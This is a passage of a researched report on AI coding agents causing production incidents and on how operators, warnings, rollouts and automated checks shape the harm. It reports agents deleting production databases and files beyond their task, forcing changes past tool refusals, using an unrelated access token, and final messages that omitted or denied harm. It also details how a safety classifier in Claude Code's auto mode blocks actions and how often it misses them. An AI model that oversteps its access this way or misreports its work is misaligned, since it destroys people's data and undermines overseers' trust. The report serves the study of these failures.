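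In the comparison version, the tests used a temporary database and everything else stayed the same. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. This is much stronger evidence than an incident report because it isolates the choice of database as the cause. The result also suggests that permission prompts would help little here, since few operators would refuse a request to run the tests. But when the researchers ran the same task in two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, both asked for permission because of the code freeze and caused no harm in six sessions.

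An agent may also override a warning itself. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes an agent that had to change one field in a database and ended up dropping 87 tables, because the project's settings file pointed at production. Database tools often refuse such a change at first, but their error messages include the option that forces it through, and an agent trying to finish its task may add that option. Madden leads engineering for Prisma, which makes database software, and uses the case to promote a new version without these options, so the account is not neutral.

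An older feature of Prisma's software contributed to another deletion in July. To plan changes to a database, the software may need a "shadow database", a disposable copy that it wipes at the start of every run without asking. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports a developer's account of giving Claude Opus 5 direct access to a website's production database. The agent ran a planning command and gave the production address as the shadow database. The software wiped all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from outdated change files. Two tables were lost because those files did not include them. The site was a personal project, and the developer could recover much of the data from backups and other sources. The account comes from a Reddit post, but the wiping matches how Prisma's software treats a shadow database.

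Credentials can give too much access in the same way. In April, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions in production, and the agent took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live data.

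The hosting company, Railway, confirms the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the token had the widest access possible. The two companies disagree about why. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process did not make the choice obvious. Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data and now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion.

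When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it is accurate. Wang and colleagues found that in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with one model, the agent's final message left out or denied the harm. The access token and the deletion are better established than the agent's claim that it guessed.

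### Links from a test copy to real files

To save space, a test copy of a project may contain links in place of its own files, which look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. A program that deletes the copy should remove the links and leave the original files alone. If it treats a link as an ordinary folder, it follows the link and deletes the originals.

This reportedly happened to a developer in September. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent had been repairing software that analyzes past stock option prices, and its tasks included rebuilding a testing environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, it followed Windows junctions, a type of link between folders, into the live files. The deletion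 also damaged the project's Git repository, and the developer could not recover the file history it held. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the fault to a cleanup script that the agent had written.

The coverage relies on one Reddit post that its author has since removed. The mechanism is familiar and the details are specific, but nobody outside the project seems to have examined the files. The case is an example of how such a deletion can happen, but it is not evidence of how often it does.

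The evidence for a similar confusion is firmer. Apple's iCloud can move a file's contents online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. An agent that copies the placeholders to a new folder and then deletes the old one destroys the files. When Wang and colleagues recreated such an incident, Codex CLI and Claude Code both destroyed the files in all three of their sessions. The placeholders passed the check the user had specified, so a careful operator relying on it would also have missed the danger.

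A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not repeat this deletion, so better agents will make up for some of these gaps. But across all the rebuilt incidents, differences between incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, and differences between the five main models explained only 2%. If a team's tests share a database with its customers, giving the tests their own database would probably help more than choosing among current models.

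### How a poor staging environment teaches operators to dismiss warnings

A wrong action causes damage immediately, while false alarms from a poor staging environment cause it later by changing how operators respond to the warnings that follow.

In the earlier example, the agent flags 18 of the online shop's 20 faulty deployments and 10% of its 980 sound ones. Now suppose that staging falls behind production, and the agent flags 30% of the sound deployments because they fail in staging for reasons that do not apply in production. It still catches the same 18 faults, but its false warnings rise from 98 to 294, and its precision falls from 15.5% to 5.8%. If staging also hides half of the faults that the agent used to catch, the result is worse still:

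| Staging environment | True warnings | False warnings | Precision | Faulty share of unflagged deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to production | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Causes extra false flags | 18 | 294 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Causes extra false flags and hides half of the faults | 9 | 294 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

At a precision of 5.8%, operators can reasonably ignore a typical warning more often. Stopping a deployment at a cost of $500 is now worthwhile only if a fault would cost more than about $8,700, compared with $3,200 before. Operators who let a $5,000 fault through would be making a sound decision on the evidence they had, but the shop would still lose $5,000. Even if a $50 check could reliably identify false warnings, checking the 196 additional ones would cost the shop another $9,800.

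Operators do not see these percentages and learn from the warnings they happen to receive. The chance that an operator's first ten warnings are all false, and could be ignored without harm, is about 19% at a precision of 15.5% and about 55% at 5.8%. Manzey and colleagues' students responded to about 16% of alarms with a precision of 10% when they could not check them. If the shop's operators responded to warnings at the same rate, they would act on about 3 of the 18 true ones.

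Operators also learn to dismiss warnings with "that's just staging." This explanation is correct for 196 of the 312 warnings, or 63%, but it can seem equally plausible for a true warning. Suppose the agent has warned forty times that the discount-codes table does not exist, and each time the table was missing only from staging. The next change uses a new gift-cards table, and the developer has forgotten the step that creates it in production. The agent again warns that a table does not exist, and an operator who was right to dismiss the previous forty warnings is likely to deploy the change.

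*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a related pattern in some coding tools that run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an area with restricted access to the rest of the computer. In 41 of the study's 290 reports, the sandbox did not suit the work, for example because it blocked legitimate tests and builds. The tools then offered to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn it off entirely, so they lost its protection when it might have mattered.

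Repairing staging would bring the warnings' precision back to 15.5% with the same agent, but operators might take longer to start taking the warnings seriously again. The warnings would look the same as before the repair, so an operator who dismisses them without checking would not find out that more of them are now true.

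## How release practices turn a mistaken decision into an outage

Suppose the online shop's operator dismisses the true warning about the gift-cards table and deploys the change. The harm could range from a few failed orders to a lost day of sales, depending on how many customers receive the new version, how long engineers take to notice the fault and reverse the change, and whether they can reverse it at all.

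### Users, minutes and staged rollouts

A simple measure of exposure multiplies users by time:

exposure = total users × share who receive the change × minutes until engineers reverse it

Suppose the shop has one million users and its engineers take 30 minutes to reverse a faulty change. If the change goes to all users at once, the exposure is 30 million user-minutes. If a staged rollout has reached only 1% of users when the engineers reverse it, the exposure is 300,000 user-minutes.

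| Release | Users exposed | Minutes until reversal | User-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | 1,000,000 | 30 | 30 million |
| To 1% first | 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 |
| To 1% first, but engineers notice late | 10,000 | 300 | 3 million |
| To everyone, with automatic reversal | 1,000,000 | 3 | 3 million |

A small group produces fewer errors, so engineers may take longer to notice them. In the third row they take ten times as long, and the exposure is still a tenth of that in a full release. A program that reverses the change as soon as errors pass a limit can reduce exposure by as much, because it shortens the time users are affected. User-minutes are only a rough guide to harm, since a sleeping customer loses nothing, while one whose card is charged twice loses money in a second.

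A staged rollout can also make it reasonable to go ahead despite a warning. Suppose a fault would cost the shop $50,000 in a full release. At a precision of 15.5%, ignoring a warning costs about $7,800 on average, while stopping costs $500. If only 1% of users receive the change, the fault costs about $500 and ignoring the warning costs about $78 on average. Releasing to the small group is then better than stopping, provided the engineers would notice the fault before they extend the release.

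Before engineers can reverse the change that caused an outage, they have to identify it, which is harder when they don't know the code well. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, conducted by the debugging company Undo. The leaders said that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, and 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem. These figures are managers' estimates, and Undo has a commercial interest in code being hard to debug. The survey also found that 81% had experienced an incident linked to AI coding tools within six months. Because a company counted after a single incident, this figure does not show how often AI-written code fails or whether it fails more than other code.

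### Faults that a small group does not reveal

A fault that affects one user in 100 will reach about 100 people in a group of 10,000, and somebody will probably complain. If it affects only one user in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that nobody in the group will encounter it, but about 100 people will after the full release. The group may also differ from other users. If it contains only the shop's domestic customers, it can't reveal a fault in foreign payments. A rollout that lasts one afternoon can't reveal a fault in a program that runs at the end of the month.

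Some faults appear only under certain loads, so they can stay hidden even after everyone has received the change. On November 12, 2026, many customers lost access to Outlook email and other Microsoft 365 services for almost a day. A defect introduced in a July update caused the outage, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed the defect: reduced capacity during planned maintenance, the move of Teams chat service traffic to the gateway servers that handle email, and peak North American use. Microsoft says its systems would normally cope with all three at once.

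The gateways had lost 14% of their capacity, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic even before the Teams traffic arrived. When servers stopped responding, the service automatically moved their traffic elsewhere, and more than 80% of the affected gateways eventually failed. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) reports that a containment system also failed.

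A staged rollout in July would probably not have caught this defect, because the update ran for months before the three conditions coincided. Laboratory tests were also unreliable because, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, newer servers were more vulnerable than those in the test labs.

### Changes that engineers cannot roll back

Rolling back a change means restoring the previous version. This works well for a program that only displays pages, but it does not recover deleted data. After the DataTalks.Club deletion, for example, restoring the old configuration could have rebuilt the servers but not recovered the students' homework. In such cases the minutes in the calculation run until someone restores a backup, and anything users entered after the backup was made may be permanently lost.

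A staged rollout also gives little protection against the mistaken deletion of a database column. The online shop can show a new page to 1% of its customers, but all its customers' records are in one table, so deleting a column removes it for everyone at once.

Rolling back the program can make matters worse. If the shop deletes the fax column and then restores an older version of the invoicing program, that version will try to use a column that no longer exists. For this reason, the agent in the earlier example advised removing the code first and the column a week later. During that week, the shop can still undo the change and has time to find any other program that needs the column. Rolling back also does not correct what the faulty version has already done, such as charging customers the wrong tax.

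### Broad access rights and the Kiro outage

An agent's access rights limit the damage it can do with one command. If it can change only one test server, a bad decision affects only that server. In practice, an agent often runs with the rights of the engineer who started it, whose job may require far more access than the task does.

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that four people familiar with the matter gave this account to the Financial Times. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which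 AWS would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. It also said no customer had asked about the interruption. A spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

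A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". The second reportedly involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, but it had also said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the incident was confined to an internal system.

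The two sides agree that Kiro had broader permissions than it should have had. Amazon is right that this was decisive, because a narrower role would have blocked the attempt to delete the environment. Amazon also argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. That is true of the permissions, but an engineer repairing the system by hand might well have tried something less drastic first. The outage therefore seems to have required both the broad role and the agent's poor choice, and "user error" describes only the broad role.

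Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the company has not said whether an engineer approved this deletion or had set Kiro to proceed without asking. Neither account mentions a warning from the agent, so there is no evidence that anyone overrode one. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

The outage reached few users but lasted 13 hours. Rebuilding a deleted environment usually takes longer than restoring a previous version, which could explain the duration, though neither side has said so. Amazon's description of the event as "brief" is hard to reconcile with 13 hours.

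### Large batches and skipped tests

Releasing many changes together makes each fault harder to find, though it does not by itself create more faults. If 2% of the shop's changes are faulty, fifty changes contain one fault on average, however the shop releases them. If it releases them one at a time, the engineers know which change to suspect when errors appear. If it releases all fifty together, the batch has a 64% chance of containing at least one fault, and the engineers have fifty changes to suspect. By repeatedly ruling out half of the remaining changes, they can find a single faulty one in about six rounds, or an hour at ten minutes a round. They may also have to consider faults that arise only when two changes interact, and fifty changes make 1,225 pairs.

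The engineers can stop the harm sooner by rolling back the whole batch, but this also removes about 49 sound changes. If those changes close security holes, the rollback reopens them.

Large batches also make an agent's warnings less useful. The agent in the running example flags 11.6% of changes. In a batch of fifty, it will flag about six on average, and 99.8% of such batches will contain at least one warning. The presence of a warning therefore gives an operator who has to approve or reject the whole batch almost no information about whether it is worse than the last one. To benefit from the warnings, the operator would have to examine each flagged change separately.

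Skipping tests raises the number of faults that reach users. Suppose the shop's tests catch three quarters of the faults that developers make, which leaves the usual 2% of deployments faulty. Without the tests, 8% would be faulty. If the agent performs as before, it flags 72 of the 80 faulty deployments in every 1,000 and 92 of the 920 sound ones:

| | Faulty deployments | True warnings | False warnings | Precision | Faults with no warning |
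|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 20 | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 2 |
| Tests skipped | 80 | 72 | 92 | 43.9% | 8 |

When the tests run, stopping at a cost of $500 is worthwhile for any fault that would cost more than $3,200, but without tests that threshold falls to about $1,140. An operator who skips the tests to meet a deadline should therefore take the agent's warnings much more seriously than usual, even though a delay is least welcome then. An operator who has learned from months of false alarms to put off warnings is likely to do the opposite. The agent may also perform worse than the table assumes, because it often relies on test results itself.

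### The outages of November 2026

The Microsoft outage was the first of several in less than a week. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, Rahmanan (2026), in *Major banks go down in America's everything-is-broken era*, and Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, describe the main ones:

| Organization | What happened | Cause given publicly |
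|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 12–13 | Email and other services failed for nearly a day | The dormant defect, and a second bug from the day before |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), November 13 | Flights stopped for about four hours, with more than 12,000 cancellations | A problem with a router in Arkansas |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | Transactions were delayed | A technical issue |
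| United Airlines, a few days after the FAA | Pilots' applications failed for 30 minutes, affecting fewer than 150 flights | A technical issue |
| National Security Agency (NSA), November 17 | A classified internal network went offline | Scheduled routine maintenance |
| Apple, November 17 | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare failed | An internal update |

Deutscher puts the number of users without email at 450 million. The number locked out at any one moment was probably lower, because access varied by region and was sometimes intermittent, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank reported problems on the same Monday as Chase's customers.

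The explanation that drew the most attention involved security patches, which close holes attackers could use. Three people familiar with private talks between members of Congress and the affected institutions told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI models had found. The sources added that the fixes temporarily overwhelmed the systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also linked botched patches to the NSA outage and the "banking outages" (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*).

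These two reports may not be independent, because Warner's staff could have heard the explanation from the same executives and officials. Warner's own statement was more cautious. It called for further investigation but, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026), gave no technical findings and did not establish a common cause.

A week later, Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, said on the record that real-time AI cybersecurity patching was behind recent banking outages (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan is well placed to know what happened at his own bank, but urgent security work is also a more flattering explanation than poor maintenance.

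The NSA publicly mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Maintenance normally includes installing patches, so this does not contradict what the agency reportedly told Congress, but "scheduled" and "routine" fit poorly with a rushed emergency fix. JPMorgan Chase blamed software bugs, which could have been introduced by a patch or been there for years.

The evidence for rushed patches is therefore fairly good for some of the banks, weaker for the NSA, and absent for several other outages. The FAA's router and Microsoft's July defect are different kinds of failure, and Apple has not described its update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed widespread patching and upgrades for the disruptions but told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the disruptions were connected. Both statements can be true if many organizations were under the same pressure and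 made separate mistakes. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, put more weight on the age of the systems, and in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) he describes new technology going "on top of really old computer systems".

Nobody has reported that an operator went ahead with one of these patches despite an agent's warning. AI's only reported role was to find the flaws and create the urgency to patch them.

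### The volume of patches and the cost of waiting

The number of patches has grown quickly. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. In November, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security firm Qualys, cited in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

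Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded a company that tests systems by attacking them, told Reuters that emergency patches now reach core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. They also tend to change components that everything else depends on. Such a patch combines several of the problems described above, because it has had little testing, arrives with many others, and can affect every user of a system at once.

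Waiting is also risky, because attackers can use the security hole in the meantime. Suppose a bank needs two days to test a patch fully, and the patch has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would cost $500,000. If the tests would catch the fault, they save $10,000 on average. Suppose a break-in would cost $4.88 million, IBM's 2024 average for a data breach. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in through that hole during the two days is below about 0.2%.

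For most flaws, the chance is probably much lower than that. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, were known to have been exploited anywhere. Attackers are unlikely to break into a given bank through any one of the others in a given two-day period. But if attackers are already using a flaw, the bank may be right to patch it at once and accept the risk of an outage. Bressers similarly argues that defenders with few resources need to know which flaws to fix first.

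The 1.4% could be too low, because defenders do not detect every attack and AI helps attackers exploit new flaws faster. The calculation also assumes that someone is free to run the tests. If 1,000 patches arrive in a month and the bank can test only 400, the other 600 flaws stay unpatched and the next month begins with a backlog. The bank must then either leave some flaws unpatched for months or install some patches with little or no testing.

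### The dispute over "a failure of implementation"

Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Fortune that the outages were "a failure of implementation". In his account, AI finds a flaw within seconds but may not predict what else the fix will break. The person who approves the patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If this is what happened, operators erred by following advice that left out the main risk, rather than by overriding the AI. That would resemble the retail incident at Amazon, where an engineer followed an AI tool's inaccurate advice. But Shah was describing a general pattern and did not cite evidence from inside a bank or the NSA. As Forlini notes, it is unclear what information the AI gave the people who approved the patches.

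Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance rejects Shah's description, although he also says that staff do not always have time to test every update fully. Steinhauer accepts outages as part of a necessary phase, much as closing a cracked bridge for repairs disrupts traffic but is better than letting it collapse.

Shah and Steinhauer agree on much of what went wrong but disagree about whether organizations could have avoided it. The bridge comparison supports patching quickly, but it does not excuse every outage. Engineers can often close a bridge one lane at a time, and a bank can similarly patch a few servers, watch them for an hour and then continue. This delays the last server by hours rather than weeks, and it exposes fewer servers to a faulty patch even when there is no time for full tests. Shah's criticism is fair wherever a bank could have done this and did not, but Steinhauer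 has the better argument where an old system runs on a single machine that has to be patched all at once. None of the affected organizations has published enough detail to show which situation it was in.

They might also be wrong to expect the pressure to ease. Steinhauer hopes the number of newly found flaws will peak and then fall as companies repair their software. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, expects more advanced models to keep finding new flaws. If Calvin is right, a team that skips tests to get through this year's patches will face the same choice next year.

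## How an agent should warn, and what it should do when overruled

Amit Shah complained that the people approving the November patches saw a recommendation but not the systems it would affect. An agent can avoid this by giving the operator the information needed to judge each warning. It also has to send few enough messages for someone to read them, and act sensibly when the operator overrules it.

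### What a useful warning contains

Suppose the agent at the online shop reviews the deletion of the fax column and writes:

> This migration may affect dependent services. Please review carefully before proceeding.

That is true of almost every database change, so the operator learns nothing from it. The operator cannot check it either, because it names nothing to check. A better warning would be:

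> Deleting the fax column from the customer table will make every invoice fail. The invoicing program read the column at 2:05 p.m. today (production log), and its current code still requests it (line 212). I have not checked the monthly accounting export because I cannot access it. It would be safer to remove the code that reads the column now and delete the column in a week. Restoring the old program will not bring the data back.

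| Part of the warning | In the example | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Deleting a column from the customer table | See that this is not another request to run tests |
| The specific harm | Invoices fail and the data is gone | Compare the loss with the cost of a delay |
| The evidence | A log entry and a line of code | Check the warning in a minute |
| What the agent could not check | The accounting export | Look there, or supply the missing fact |
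| A safer alternative | Code first, column later | Continue without taking the risk |

The evidence probably matters most, because the students Manzey and colleagues tested almost never ignored an alarm they could check. The alternative can lower the cost of heeding the warning. Removing the code first might cost $50, compared with $500 for a postponement. If both prevent the same loss, heeding a typical warning is worthwhile when the fault would cost more than about $320, instead of $3,200.

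In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built a similar agent. It diagnoses failures in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, and posts a brief in the engineers' chat channel. Its instructions forbid any claim that the retrieved data does not support. The agent must cite its evidence, list the data it failed to obtain, and write "Unknown" instead of guessing.

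The researchers caused ten different failures in a test system, and the agent named the right root cause each time, although reviewers rated two of the ten diagnoses only partly correct. Six on-call engineers then read some of the briefs. All six relied on the diagnosis but questioned the recommended fixes, with some reason, since one fix was to look up a program in Amazon's registry when it had come from a different one. This is a small sample from one company, but it suggests that the safer alternative is the part of a warning most likely to be wrong. An agent should present it separately from the evidence, so that a poor suggestion does not discredit a correct warning.

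One engineer described a real failure that the agent had diagnosed correctly but incompletely. The agent reported that a program could not be downloaded, but not that a cleanup policy had deleted it, because it had no access to the AWS records that would have shown the deletion. Nothing in the brief indicated this gap. Besides listing failed queries, an agent should therefore name relevant systems it cannot query. It should name them only when the gap matters to the action at hand, because people would soon stop reading a standard disclaimer on every warning.

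Four of the six engineers found the briefs too dense to use under stress, and several asked for a one- or two-sentence summary at the top. The first sentence of the warning about the fax column is such a summary.

Two engineers found the confidence label useful, while three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. Because language models judge their own confidence poorly, Senja and colleagues had a fixed rule calculate the label from the share of queries that succeeded and the number of other sources that contributed. The label therefore measured how much evidence the agent had gathered, but engineers wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right. *Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) describes a simpler method, used by Adobe's alert agent. If the agent is still unsure after five rounds of checking its own findings, it sends its best hypothesis with an explicit uncertainty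 tag. The tag is honest, but naming the accounting export is more useful because it gives the operator somewhere to look.

### How often people bypassed different browser warnings

For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used statistics from Firefox and Chrome to record how people responded to more than 25 million warnings during ordinary browsing. The browsers warned about malware sites, which can infect a computer, and phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. They also warned when they could not confirm a website's identity. People bypassed these warnings at very different rates:

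| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unconfirmed identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Precision probably explains much of the difference between the rows. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas a harmless configuration mistake can trigger an identity warning. People may have bypassed more of the identity warnings because they had learned this.

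The 37-percentage-point gap between the two browsers' identity warnings is harder to explain. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the clicks mattered, because Chrome's malware warnings required more clicks than Firefox's, yet people bypassed them more often. Firefox's design was more alarming, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted". Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, so people never had the chance to heed an ordinary warning there. That could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

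The way each browser remembered past decisions may account for more of the difference. By default, Firefox remembered when someone had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome repeated its warning on every visit. Someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times would therefore bypass 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite behaving the same way in both. Chrome users may also have paid less attention because they saw more repeats. An agent could similarly remember that an operator has accepted a particular risk. Its memory should be as narrow as Firefox's, which covered one certificate on one site, so an operator who has accepted the loss of the fax column should still be warned about the loss of any other column.

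Akhawe and Felt also found some evidence for specific wording. Chrome's main identity warning explained the particular error, and people bypassed 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates but 81.8% of those about an unknown issuer. Firefox gave the details only in its last dialog box, after people had clicked twice, and confirmation rates there for the four most common errors differed by less than eight percentage points. An agent should therefore state the specific harm in its first message, before the operator has decided. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study did not assign the designs at random and the two browsers may have attracted different people.

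Technical skill does not seem to stop people from bypassing warnings. Users of Chrome's experimental daily version, who tend to be more technical, bypassed 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version, though this pattern did not hold for every type of warning. Familiarity with a site may matter too. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that people heeded Chrome's malware warnings more consistently for sites they had never visited. An operator who has run the same script fifty times may likewise discount a warning about it.

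The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because Google has replaced Chrome's identity warning with a design that makes the safe choice visually prominent. In a field experiment, the new design raised the share of people who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points, but it failed to help them understand the threat. Getting people to heed warnings they don't understand is worthwhile when nearly every warning is right. At the online shop, however, the agent gives 18 true warnings and 98 false ones, so a rise of 30 points would stop about 5 more faulty deployments and 29 more sound ones. An agent's warnings therefore need to help operators tell true warnings from false ones. A modern agent can help with this much more than a browser could in 2013, because it can search the logs and name the program that would fail.

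Better wording has no effect if the operator does not look at the warning. A team should make warnings look different from permission prompts, since the students in the app store experiment stayed more alert when the warnings' appearance varied.

### Filtering and grouping alerts

*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce alerts at a large internet company. More than 70% of the company's systems sent at least 200 alerts a minute on average. Many of the alerts came from overly sensitive thresholds or from regular events such as a nightly restart.

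AlertGuardian first adds an imaginary alert that fires every minute, whatever happens. A small statistical model uses the timing and contents of real alerts to learn which ones behave most like this constant noise, and discards them. The researchers chose a small model because a language model would have been too slow and expensive for so many alerts. A language model then reads the remaining alerts from each minute, along with company documents and past incident reports. If nobody needs to act, it sends nothing. Otherwise it combines the related alerts into one summary with a probable cause and a suggested fix.

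A third component proposes changes to the rules that produce the noise. Every 30 minutes, a group of agents looks for rules to merge or adjust and tests each proposal against past alerts to check that it would not have hidden a critical one. Engineers make the final decision on each proposal.

In tests on four services, the filter removed 93.8% to 95.5% of alerts, compared with about 84% to 85% when the researchers kept only the alerts marked as severe. Engineers accepted 375 of the 1,174 proposed rule changes, or 32%. They accepted 81% of the proposals to remove duplicate rules but only 11% of those to add time conditions, such as ignoring a daily spike. In a pilot on a gaming platform, alerts fell from 300,000 to about 15,000 a day, and the average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21.

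The recovery times come from a before-and-after comparison on a single platform, so other improvements may have contributed. The filter may also have dropped some critical alerts. In the pilot, it scored 0.92 on a measure that combines the share of critical alerts it kept with the share of kept alerts that were critical, so it could have lost anywhere from none to about 15% of the critical alerts.

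This method also treats constant alerts as harmless, which is sometimes wrong. The filter would probably discard an alert that fires every minute for months because nobody has repaired a failed backup.

Unlike monitoring alerts, each deployment warning may appear only once, so a filter has much less to learn from. But merging duplicates, the easiest part of AlertGuardian, should transfer well. If two agents raise the same concern about the fax column, a program can merge their comments into one warning that lists both agents' evidence. The operator then reads one message and can see whether the second agent found anything new.

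### Reviewing a plan instead of each command

An operator can also approve a whole plan once, and the agent then asks again only if it needs to depart from the plan. If deleting the fax column takes 20 commands, one review replaces 20 prompts. The operator can also see from the plan whether the agent would delete the column before removing the code that uses it, which a prompt for the delete command alone wouldn't show.

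The case for plan review rests on indirect evidence. Claude Code users reject a far larger share of plans than of permission prompts, but many of those rejections may be about taste, and they do not show how many dangerous plans people catch. Grigorev, whose agent later deleted the DataTalks.Club database, realized from the length of a Terraform plan that something was wrong. A direct test would hide the same dangerous step in a plan for one group and in a series of prompts for another.

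A weakness of plan review is that the agent writes the plan before it has seen everything. Grigorev's agent proposed "terraform destroy" only after its first method of deleting the duplicates had run into trouble. Approval of a plan should therefore lapse when the agent proposes an action that isn't in the plan, especially one that involves a deletion.

### An automated check for routine actions

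Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which of the agent's actions the second model checks in the operator's place. Reading and searching files need no check, and neither do edits inside the project, which a developer can review and undo later. The second model checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

That model first decides quickly whether to block an action, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons step by step before making a final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

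| Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorized actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out private data missed, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The real actions came from Anthropic employees, before auto mode became the default. In the company's later study of dangerous commands, the check missed 11%.

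Even when a check has a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most of its blocks can be mistaken. Suppose one in every 1,000 checked actions is unauthorized. The check then blocks about 0.8 unauthorized actions and 4 harmless ones per 1,000, so about 17% of its blocks are correct. An operator who received these blocks as warnings would soon have reason to ignore them. In auto mode, the agent receives each block instead, along with the reason for it. It usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt the operator.

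After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands control back to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. False alarms alone would cause 20 blocks only after about 5,000 checked actions, so reaching 20 sooner suggests that the agent is attempting something unusual or that the check does not suit the work.

Anthropic reports in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Operators should find rarer interruptions easier to take seriously, but this figure measures only how long the agent runs between them. One engineer in the article, Chad Kunsman of the payroll company Gusto, still leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. The article is a customer story on Anthropic's own site, but Kunsman's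 practice matches the company's advice for high-stakes changes.

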